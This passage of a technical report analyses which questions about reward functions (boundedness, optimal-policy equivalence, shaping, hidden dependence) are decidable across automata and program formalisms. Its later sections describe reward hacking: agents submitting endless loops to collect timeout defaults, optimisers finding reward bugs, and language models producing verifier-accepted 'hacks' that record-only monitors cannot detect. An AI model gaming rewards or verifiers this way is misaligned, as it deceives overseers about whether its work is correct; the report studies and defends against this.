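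Under the stricter definition, the question can be as hard as whether a program halts on every input. Suppose the agent observes a whole number n but not a secret bit. If the secret is 0, the reward program returns 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs a program e on n and then returns 0. The reward ignores the secret for every n exactly when e halts on every input, and deciding whether a program does so is Π2-complete.

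The general question, with a termination-sensitive comparison at each observation, also has the Π2 form, because for every halting run with one secret, some halting run with the other must give the same reward. The question is Π2-complete, by an argument derived here. Pérez-Acle proves that confidentiality is at the same level, in a setting where the program publishes whole sequences but has only one secret bit as input.

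### Code that never reads the hidden value

A designer can avoid these difficulties by asking whether the code ever reads the hidden value. If h is an ordinary parameter and the function's text never mentions it again, the reward ignores h. This check always finishes, but it rejects some rewards that also ignore h:

```
def reward(before, after, light):
    bonus = 1 if light == "on" else 0
    delivery = 1 if (before, after) == ("K", "O") else 0
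    return delivery + bonus - bonus
```

This function reads the light, but the bonus cancels out, so the function always returns the same reward as the coffee table. A better checker could detect this cancellation, but no checker can detect every program that reads a hidden value without letting it affect the output. The designer can delete the bonus, and the function will then pass the check.

In real code, checking a reward function's parameters isn't enough, because the function can also read a file or the clock, or call another function that does. In Python, it can build a variable's name while it runs, so a text search for that name may find nothing. As with rewards that read whole histories, restricting what the function receives is safer than inspecting its code, provided the code can't access anything else.

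The code must not keep information between calls either. A function that receives only the current step can still reward only the first delivery by setting a global variable called `delivered`. If the software starts every call from the same state, the function can't do this.

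## Which reward formalisms beyond finite-state machines stay decidable

All five questions are decidable for reward machines, but none is decidable for reward programs in general. Several formalisms between these two each add one feature to a finite-state machine, such as counters, a stack or a choice between several runs. Which questions become undecidable depends on the feature.

### Two counters

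*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed number of counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a whole number that can't fall below 0. At each step the automaton reads a label and tests which counters are at 0. The internal state, the label and the test results determine the next internal state, the reward, and a fixed amount to add to or subtract from each counter.

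In one task, an agent visits the letter A until it turns into a B, and must then visit the letter C as many times as it visited A. The automaton adds 1 to a counter at each A, subtracts 1 at each C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to 0. In another task, the agent collects a random amount of mail and makes one coffee for each item. An automaton with two counters and three internal states can handle any amount of mail, whereas a reward machine needs more states as the maximum amount grows.

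Two counters are also enough to run any program, a result that Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Marvin Minsky's 1967 book. The simulation starts from a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Split the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks, one for each side. To move along the tape, the machine takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.
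2. Store each stack as a number whose last digit is the top symbol. Pushing 7 onto 352 gives 3,527, so a push multiplies by 10 and adds the new digit. A pop divides by 10, and the remainder is the symbol removed.
3. To multiply a counter by 10, repeatedly subtract 1 from it and add 10 to an empty counter until the first one reaches 0. Division works in reverse, with the remainder kept in the internal state. The two stacks and this helper need three counters.
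4. Store the three numbers a, b and c in a single counter as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. Adding 1 to a doubles the counter, and a is 0 exactly if the counter is odd. The second counter helps with the multiplications and divisions.

The test for zero is essential, because without it the automaton couldn't tell when a multiplication had finished.

We can now show that no algorithm decides whether a counting reward automaton ever gives a particular reward. The definition allows silent steps, in which the automaton changes without reading a label. An endless series of silent steps would mean that the next reward never arrives, so we avoid them. Instead, the environment produces the neutral label "tick" at every step. Given a program M and an input w, the automaton works as follows:

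1. At the first tick, it adds the number that encodes w to a counter and gives a reward of 0.
2. At each later tick, it carries out one step of the two-counter simulation of M and gives a reward of 0.
3. If the simulation reaches the end of M, it gives a reward of 1, and then 0 forever.

This automaton gives a reward at every tick, and it gives a reward of 1 at some tick if and only if M halts on w. An algorithm that decides whether a reward of 1 ever occurs would therefore decide the halting problem. The environment needs only one room and one action. This report derives the reduction from Minsky's result.

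Once M has halted, the same automaton can give the simulation template's rewards for three other questions, so comparing optimal policies, recognising shaping and detecting hidden dependence are undecidable too. The rewards are always bounded, because the automaton's definition lists only finitely many. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether the rewards stay within a given bound smaller than the largest one listed, since that reward may never occur.

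### One counter or one stack

Some tasks need only one counter. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must reach a target without draining its battery. Every action uses one unit of charge, and each step spent at a charging station adds one. If the battery has no maximum charge, no reward machine can express this task, but one counter can track the charge.

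A pushdown reward machine adds a stack to an ordinary reward machine. At each step, its internal state, the label and the top symbol of the stack determine the reward, the next internal state and a string of symbols that replaces the top one. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. On the way out, the machine pushes each direction the agent takes. On the way back, it pops the top symbol if the agent's step reverses that direction. An ordinary reward machine can't do this for routes of any length, because it has finitely many internal states and would need a different one for each outward route, since the correct way back from one route is wrong for any other.

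A counter works like a stack with only one kind of symbol, plus a marker at the bottom. Varricchione and colleagues use this to translate every one-counter automaton into a pushdown reward machine. When the counter decreases, their translation gives the reward on a silent step, but their product counts only rewards on steps that read a label. Moving the reward to the step that reads the label fixes this. They note that automata with a stack are strictly more expressive than those with one counter and strictly less expressive than those with two.

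A policy can become much larger if the agent sees the stack. If there are g stack symbols and the machine pushes at most one per step, the number of possible stacks over n steps can grow like gⁿ. With one symbol for each of four directions, there are more than a trillion possible stacks over 20 steps. If the agent sees only the top k symbols, the number it can distinguish is about gᵏ for runs of any length. Counters don't avoid this growth. To check whether a string of 0s and 1s is followed by its own reversal, any counting automaton needs a different configuration for each possible first half, so the number of configurations grows exponentially with the string's length.

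In the maze, the agent needs only the top symbol, since it determines the next step back. An agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. An agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did one trained with counters. But the top symbol isn't always enough. In a cleaning task with up to five stains on the stack, only the agent that could see all five symbols learned to request the right amount of soap every time.

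### What stays decidable with a stack

A pushdown reward machine lists finitely many rewards, so its reward is always bounded. Whether the agent can reach a particular reward is harder to decide, because the stack can grow without limit and the product of the machine and the environment then has infinitely many states. A finite search still works if it tracks only the top stack symbol.

The search first collects shortcuts between pairs, where a pair is a room and an internal state. A shortcut (x, g, y) means that an agent at pair x with g on top of the stack can reach pair y just as g and everything pushed in its place have been removed. Steps that pop g give the first shortcuts. If a step replaces g with two symbols, and known shortcuts remove both in turn, the whole sequence forms another shortcut. There are finitely many possible shortcuts, so this process ends. The designer then searches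 all reachable combinations of a pair and a top symbol, using the shortcuts to get back to symbols lower in the stack. *Improved Undecidability Results for Reachability Games on Recursive Timed Automata* (2014) cites a polynomial-time method for recursive state machines, which use a stack in the same way.

This search also finds every reward that each step in the building can give, so the designer can check whether the reward depends on the past, as with a reward machine. If it does, it can't be shaping with a potential on the rooms. Otherwise, it is equivalent to a table, and the designer can use the linear equations from the shaping section to determine whether it is such shaping.

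We can compare the outputs of two pushdown reward machines using Géraud Sénizergues's theorem that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same strings. According to *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018), the known proofs are hard to understand, and the question is undecidable for nondeterministic automata.

The theorem is about automata that accept or reject, but it also applies to reward machines, because we can turn each one into an automaton that reads pairs of a label and a reward, and rejects as soon as a reward differs from the one the machine would give. This automaton is deterministic because the internal state, the label and the top stack symbol determine the reward. Two machines give the same rewards on every label sequence exactly when their automata accept the same sequences of pairs. If only sequences that can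 occur in the building matter, the automaton can also track the room. We assume that the machine gives rewards only on steps that read a label, and that every series of silent steps ends.

We can also use Sénizergues's theorem to decide whether the reward depends on a hidden light, provided the light can be on or off at any step, whatever happened before. We make two versions of the machine that also accept labels with the light left blank. One treats a blank as "on" and the other treats it as "off". By the theorem, an algorithm can check whether the two versions always give the same rewards. They do if the reward ignores the light. If it doesn't, some pair of histories that differ in the light at only one step have different rewards, because we can turn any pattern of lights into any other by changing one step at a time. Leaving the light blank at that step makes the two versions disagree.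 This argument, derived here, avoids self-composition because running two copies of the machine side by side would need two stacks, which are as powerful as two counters.

### Optimal policies with a stack or a counter

Hahn and colleagues study environments made of finite MDPs that can call one another like functions in a program, with a stack to record unfinished calls. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given number, and extend the result to discounted rewards.

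The proof in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* uses probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter. No algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some word with a probability above a given threshold, and the proof builds on this result.

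The undecidability proof by Hahn and colleagues needs a small repair. They stop the run with a fixed probability δ at each letter and ask whether some word succeeds with probability at least 1/2. A word of n letters succeeds with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, so only short words can qualify, and a finite search would decide the question. The proof works if stopped runs receive a reward of 1/2 instead of 0, because a word's expected reward is then above 1/2 exactly when its original probability of success is above 1/2.

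This theorem concerns the best return under one reward, in an environment with a stack. Comparing two pushdown reward machines in a finite environment needs a further argument, which is derived here. Suppose the agent can press coloured buttons and sees a die roll at every step. The machine pushes the colour of each button onto its stack. When the agent presses "start", the machine begins popping one colour per step, and the colour and the die roll determine its next internal state. When the stack is empty, the machine gives a reward of 1 if it is in an accepting state and −1 otherwise.

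The agent sees every roll, but it must choose the whole sequence of colours before any roll that matters, so it is choosing a word for a probabilistic finite automaton. If the automaton accepts this word with probability P and the reward arrives at step T, the expected return is γᵀ(2P − 1).

Fijalkow's *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* includes a theorem of Condon and Lipton that no algorithm can distinguish automata that accept some word with a probability above 0.9 from those that accept every word with a probability below 0.1, even if every automaton it receives is of one kind or the other. Pressing "start" after the right word has a positive return if the automaton is of the first kind, but pressing it always has a negative return if the automaton is of the second kind, so the agent should then never press it. The agent should also never press "start" under another reward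 that always gives −1 when the stack is empty. These two rewards make the same policies optimal exactly when the automaton is of the second kind, so no algorithm can decide for every pair of pushdown reward machines whether they make the same policies optimal. The argument needs random outcomes, and the question seems to be open for deterministic environments such as the three-room building.

With one counter instead of a stack, the comparison leads to an open problem in number theory. A linear recurrence sequence calculates each new term from the previous k terms:

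uₙ₊ₖ = α₁uₙ₊ₖ₋₁ + … + αₖuₙ

The Positivity problem is to decide whether such a sequence ever falls below 0. Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, explain that nobody knows whether this problem is decidable, and that an algorithm for k = 6 would be a major breakthrough. They also cite a proof that it is at least as hard to decide whether the probability Pₙ of being in a given state of a finite random process after n steps is at least p for some n ≥ 1.

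To turn this into a question about rewards, we let the agent choose n by waiting, which adds 1 to the counter at each step. After it presses "start", each die roll advances the process one step and subtracts 1 from the counter. At 0, the machine gives a reward of 1 − p if the process is in the right state and −p otherwise, so the expected reward is Pₙ − p. Discounting brings this closer to 0 but doesn't change its sign. If every Pₙ is below p, the agent should never press "start". If some Pₙ is at least p, pressing "start" after n steps is at least as good as waiting forever. An algorithm that compared this reward with one that always gives −1 at the end would therefore solve the Positivity problem.

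The agent's chance of earning a reward is similarly hard to calculate with one counter. According to Piribauer and Baier, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy makes the counter fall below 0 with probability 1, but they prove that deciding whether the highest such probability exceeds a given number is at least as hard as the Positivity problem.

### Choosing the best of several runs

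The machines so far are deterministic, so each label sequence leads to exactly one run. A weighted automaton can have several. It has finitely many internal states and a number on each transition, and its score for a label sequence is the highest total over all its runs. (Many papers use the lowest total, which is equivalent if we reverse the signs.)

For example, a designer may want to score the coffee agent on its best final stretch. Each delivery adds 1 and each step spent waiting subtracts 1, counting only from the starting point that gives the highest total. The automaton has one state for "not counting yet" and one for "counting", and can switch from the first to the second at any step.

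Krob (1992), in *The Equality Problem for Rational Series with Multiplicities in the Tropical Semiring*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether two such automata always give the same score. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2011), in *What's decidable about weighted automata?*, gave a simpler proof that uses two-counter machines. The idea is to treat the labels as a record of what the two-counter machine did, and to have each run of the automaton look for one kind of mistake:

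- One run checks that the instructions follow the program. Its total is −1 if the record reaches the end of the program without a mistake, and 0 otherwise.
- Wherever the record claims that a counter is at 0, another run adds up the earlier changes to that counter and subtracts 1. The total is at least 0 if the counter was actually above 0.
- Wherever the record claims that a counter is above 0, another run adds up the earlier changes with their signs reversed. The total is at least 0 if the counter was actually at 0.

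A correct record of a halting computation has a score of −1, while every other sequence has a score of at least 0. Adding a run whose total is always 0 therefore changes the score of some sequence if and only if the two-counter machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether the automata with and without this run are equivalent. Almagor and colleagues show that the weights −1, 0 and 1 are enough for undecidability. The problem remains undecidable without negative weights, because adding 1 to every weight raises both automata's scores by the length of the sequence and so doesn't affect the comparison.

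Deterministic reward machines avoid this problem because each label adds one reward to one total. If two machines have the same total after every label sequence, they give the same reward at every step, and the designer can check this by searching the pairs of internal states. In a weighted automaton, the best run before a label may differ from the best run after it, so the change in score may not equal the weight of any single transition.

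Some questions about these scores are still easy. Finding the highest possible score is a search for the longest path, because the designer can choose the labels and the run together. The score has no upper limit exactly when the path can include a cycle with a positive total.

Comparing optimal policies is undecidable. Suppose the environment produces random labels, and the agent then chooses between their score and a fixed reward of −1/2. For the automaton above, taking the score is always the only optimal choice if and only if the two-counter machine never halts. Hidden dependence is also undecidable. If a secret bit determines which of two automata calculates the score, then the score does not depend on the bit if and only if the automata are equivalent.

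However, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* that an algorithm can decide whether some deterministic automaton gives the same scores as a given weighted automaton. For discounted totals, *Probabilistic Weighted Automata* (2009) listed as open the question of whether every sequence's score reaches a given threshold.

### The five questions for each formalism

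The table assumes a finite environment that the designer knows. For shaping, the potential may depend only on the room. For hidden dependence, the hidden value can change freely at any step. Answers without a cited source are derived here.

| Question | One counter | One stack | Two or more counters | Best of several runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reward bounded? | Decidable: always yes | Decidable: always yes | Decidable: always yes | Decidable for an upper limit, by looking for positive cycles |
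| Can the agent reach a stated maximum? | Decidable, as for a stack | Decidable, by a search with shortcuts | Undecidable, from Minsky's result | Decidable, by finding the longest path |
| Does it make the same policies optimal as another reward? | No result found; an algorithm would solve the Positivity problem | Undecidable if outcomes are random, from Condon and Lipton's theorem | Undecidable, by the simulation template | Undecidable if labels are random, from the proof by Almagor and colleagues |
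| Is it potential-based shaping? | Decidable, as for a stack | Decidable, by listing the rewards for each step | Undecidable, by the simulation template | No result found |
| Does it ignore a hidden value? | Decidable, as for a stack | Decidable, from Sénizergues's theorem | Undecidable, by the simulation template | Undecidable, from the theorem by Krob |

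## What time limits and finite memory change

The undecidability arguments so far assume that reward programs have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A reward program on a machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m internal states, so it is a reward machine, and all five questions are decidable for reward machines. Checking them is practical for very small programs but far too slow for most others.

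### Timeouts

Whether a timeout makes a question decidable depends on how the designer sets it. The simulation template runs M for n steps on a history of n steps, so it takes longer on longer histories. Suppose the training software stops any call still running after T steps and gives a reward of 0. If each step handles a fixed number of bits, the program can read only finitely many bits of the history before it stops. Finitely many cases then determine all its rewards, and an algorithm can check every case.

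A time limit that grows with the history doesn't make these properties decidable, because the template can stay within it. Code that can save data between calls needs a memory limit as well as a fixed time limit per call, because otherwise it can simulate one more step of M on each call.

A timeout can also change the reward. The software has to return a default reward when time runs out. If that default is higher than the reward for failing, an agent that writes code can gain by submitting an endless loop. If the limit is in seconds instead of steps, the reward also depends on how busy the machine is, which the agent usually can't observe.

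### Counting the cases

A reward program that reads a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. At a billion evaluations per second, a designer can try them all in about four seconds. A 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying them all at the same rate takes about 585 years. A million processors would finish in about five hours, but they would need about 10¹⁶ years if the program read two 64-bit numbers. A robot reward that reads the three-dimensional positions of an object and a goal takes six such numbers as input.

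Memory makes the numbers even larger. A program that uses one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) can have up to 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, internal states.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* answers the objection that real computers are finite by arguing that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it. This regress matters less for rewards, because a designer can prove that one particular checker is correct instead of listing its states. The preprint also recommends designing systems to stop within a tractable number of steps, such as 2⁸⁰, rather than relying on the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with a megabit of memory. But 2⁸⁰ steps take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

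### Code without loops

A designer might hope to avoid trying every input by reading the code, especially if the code is short and has no loops. The following reward reads three switches, each on or off:

```
def reward(a, b, c):
    if (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c):
        return 1
    return 0
```

Two of the eight settings earn 1: the one with a and c on and b off, and the one with only b on. Any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can replace this one, so deciding whether some input earns 1 amounts to deciding whether some setting makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

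A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Here the certificate is the setting of the switches. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because every other problem in NP translates into them. No known algorithm solves them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and most researchers think none exists.

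Deciding whether loop-free code on k-bit inputs ever returns a given reward is therefore NP-complete. This assumes that numbers have a fixed size and that the code calls no other functions, so that each run is quick. Without a fixed size, squaring a number 100 times could produce one with about 2¹⁰⁰ digits. Deciding whether the reward never exceeds B is coNP-complete, so "no" answers have short certificates instead. Replacing the 1 in the code with B + 1 shows this, because the reward then stays within the bound exactly when no setting makes the formula true.

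Three earlier reductions also work with "the formula is true" in place of "M has halted":

- A reward that returns a secret bit when the formula is true, and 0 otherwise, ignores the secret exactly if the formula is never true.
- A reward that favours answer "B" when a k-bit prompt makes the formula true, and "A" otherwise, has the same best answers as one that always favours "A" exactly if the formula is never true.
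- An added term that depends on the action only in states that make the formula true, and is 0 elsewhere, is potential-based shaping exactly if the formula is never true, provided that different actions can lead to the same next state.

These adaptations, derived for this report, show that the questions stay hard even when every program is short and fast, though only in the worst case. Programs called SAT solvers can settle many large formulas that come from real code, so one is worth trying before giving up on an exact answer.

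### Environments described by programs

The environment can be a program too. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions that each toss one coin. A few lines can describe this, but the equivalent table has 1,024 states and about ten million transition probabilities. Liberatore describes transitions and rewards by circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, because a reasonably small circuit can represent any function computable in polynomial time.

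For tables, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy achieves a given expected reward. For compact descriptions, the corresponding question is whether some plan reaches a goal with high enough probability. According to Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, this question is PSPACE-complete if the plan may take at most polynomially many actions, and EXP-complete without that limit. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time. EXP-complete problems provably need exponential time.

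Comparing optimal policies is at least as hard, because the designer can add an option to quit for a fixed reward, as in the argument about POMDPs. Littman and colleagues note that extending these results to discounted rewards may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1, so a designer who fixes γ = 0.9 may face an easier problem.

Liberatore points out that the table version looks easy only because its input is already exponentially long. He also proves that some optimal policies have no compact description, even as a circuit, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. In such cases the optimal policy would be too long for a designer to write down and inspect, even if the designer didn't have to compute it.

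*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) observes that a step limit written in binary amounts to a short description of an exponentially large MDP, with a separate layer of states for each step. For example, a limit of a million steps fits in 20 bits but produces a million copies of the environment's states.

### The budget theorem

Even for a single input and a fixed time limit, no checker can be both always correct and much faster than running the program. Pérez-Acle proved this for programs that may perform a forbidden operation. For rewards, we can take the forbidden operation to be returning 1. Suppose a checker receives a program's text and a limit T, and outputs "yes" if the program returns 1 within T steps and "no" otherwise. Now consider this program, which contains its own text:

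```
def reward(history):
    if checker(OWN_TEXT, T) == "no":
        return 1
    return 0
```

If the checker quickly outputs "no", the program returns 1 within the limit, and if it quickly outputs "yes", the program returns 0, so either answer is wrong. The checker can be right only if it takes so long that the program runs out of time before returning anything, in which case the correct answer is "no".

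The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The checker always halts and is correct for every program and every limit.
- A program can run the checker without slowing it down too much.
- A program can contain its own text and the number T without becoming much longer.

The theorem's lower bound on the checker's running time depends on the slowdown. If the program needs one step for each step of the checker, the checker has to use almost the whole budget of T steps. If the program needs ten, the bound is only about T/10. If the slowdown is quadratic, so that t steps of the checker take the program about t² steps, the bound is about the square root of T.

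The program is short even when T is large, since a limit of a billion steps can be written in 30 bits. So if the slowdown is at most polynomial, no checker that is always correct runs in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of bits in T.

Pérez-Acle tested this with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, giving each checker the program written to defeat it. The checker that simulated every step up to the limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

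A similar argument applies to memory. A checker that is always correct about programs with m bits of memory must use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise, one of those programs could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

A designer can run a reward program on one input under a time limit and block any forbidden output. No checker that is always correct can do much better in the worst case. Checking all k-bit inputs this way can take 2^k runs. The budget theorem doesn't rule out a method that avoids some of those runs, but the NP-completeness result makes a fast one unlikely.

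A checker can be faster if it sometimes gives no verdict, but it may then fail to accept many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "accept only models in which the forbidden operation never appears" on every deterministic model with three, four or five states. The rule never accepted a harmful model, but the share of harmless models it accepted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five.

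### How often random programs cause trouble

The 2.2 million random programs mentioned earlier show how often a short test fails on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 of them at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple machine with whole-number registers and instructions such as "add 1" and "jump". About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they eventually performed the forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and accepted it if it had not performed that operation by then.

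| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | None at length 4, rising to 30.2% at length 24 |
| 16 | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 | Two programs in total |
| 128 or more | None |

Half the unsafe programs of each length acted within the first two to six steps, and the slowest acted at step 123. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction adversarial rather than typical. For any fixed test, some programs act only after it ends, but programs made of random instructions seldom wait long.

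The zero in the last row covers only programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could establish. The simulation labelled a program only if it stopped, repeated an earlier configuration or met one of a few other conclusive conditions. Unresolved programs were left out of the error rates. A program that waits extremely long before it acts is hard to resolve, so the method tends to exclude the cases a test would get wrong.

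A longer test didn't remove every type of error. One test compared what a program published for two values of a secret. However far the time limit rose above 64 steps, this test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the harmless programs, depending on their length. Each rejected program published the same endless sequence for both values but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped. A designer who compares two reward programs should therefore match their outputs by time step in the environment, not by how much each has produced after a second of computing.

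### Why these rates don't carry over to real reward code

The random programs could use only the constants 0 to 7. Pérez-Acle describes a program that counts down from d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 7 it does so at step 17, but a person could just as easily write d = 10,000. Real reward code often contains constants that large, for example to make the task harder after 10,000 training steps. One of his handwritten test programs is simple, but it searches for a square of at least a million and first performs the forbidden operation at step 1,001, about eight times later than the slowest unsafe program in the random sample.

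Statistics about random programs also depend heavily on the programming language. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all Turing machines in a common model, where the tape has a left end and the computation stops if the machine moves past it. A large random machine keeps entering new states at first, so its moves left or right are like coin tosses. Such a random walk eventually reaches the left end with probability 1, and almost all machines fall off the tape before they repeat a state. The proof doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions.

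Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls such a result "an anomaly stealing the result", because it holds for a reason that has little to do with the difficulty of interesting programs. He invents a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. The language can still express every computation, but almost all its programs halt immediately, so checking for the spaces is nearly always enough to decide whether a program halts.

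The share of hard programs can also stay above a fixed positive level as programs get longer. Valmari considers languages in which any string of data may follow the program and the program can read it. Each such language has a positive constant c, the same for every tester, such that a tester that never gives a wrong answer fails on at least a share c of all programs up to size n, once n is large enough. So no general law makes hard programs rare, and a rate measured in one language doesn't carry over to Python.

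Language models and people don't write code by choosing random instructions, and agents don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose a reward function has a bug that makes it return 1,000 when eight bytes of the input have particular values. A random input triggers the bug with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so random testing has no realistic chance of finding it. But if the reward also rises slightly for each correct byte, an agent that varies one byte at a time will find the bug within 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. The designer should therefore also test the function on inputs from an optimiser that searches for high rewards. If the optimiser finds no bug, that is better evidence than passing random tests, but it doesn't prove that the function has none.

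### When the record doesn't contain the answer

Some questions about a reward remain open even with unlimited computing power, because the available data fit more than one answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models rewarded by an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for code. The verifier gives 1 to every correct response, but it may also give 1 to some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Training can then increase the reward while the share of correct responses falls.

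Suppose a model gives two different responses to a prompt and the verifier accepts both. Both may be correct, or the second may be a hack. The prompts, responses, rewards and training updates are the same in either case, so a monitor that has only this record must raise an alarm equally often in both. If it raises an alarm 80% of the time when there is a hack, it also raises a false alarm 80% of the time when there is none. Moya and colleagues prove this for every monitor whose only information about correctness comes from the verifier.

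Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks is not enough to identify them. For any monitor and any accepted response, there is a way of assigning correctness that fits the record and makes the monitor wrong about that response at least half the time. No adjustment to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. If the record would still fit with the hacks and correct responses swapped, an adjustment that suppresses the hacks under one assignment suppresses the correct responses under the other.

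These results assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and they allow every assignment of correctness consistent with its verdicts. A person reading the responses may well recognise a hack, but only by using knowledge of the task that the verifier's rewards don't contain. Planted exploits, described in the section on maximal rewards, also add information, because the designer knows in advance which actions are hacks.

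This limit differs from undecidability and needs a different remedy. It holds even with one prompt and two responses, where a designer could tabulate the verifier's rewards immediately, so a faster computer or a simpler programming language wouldn't remove it. Moya and colleagues propose audits, which reveal whether selected responses are truly correct. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. Each audit rules out every assignment that disagrees with its result, but assignments that differ only on unaudited responses remain possible.
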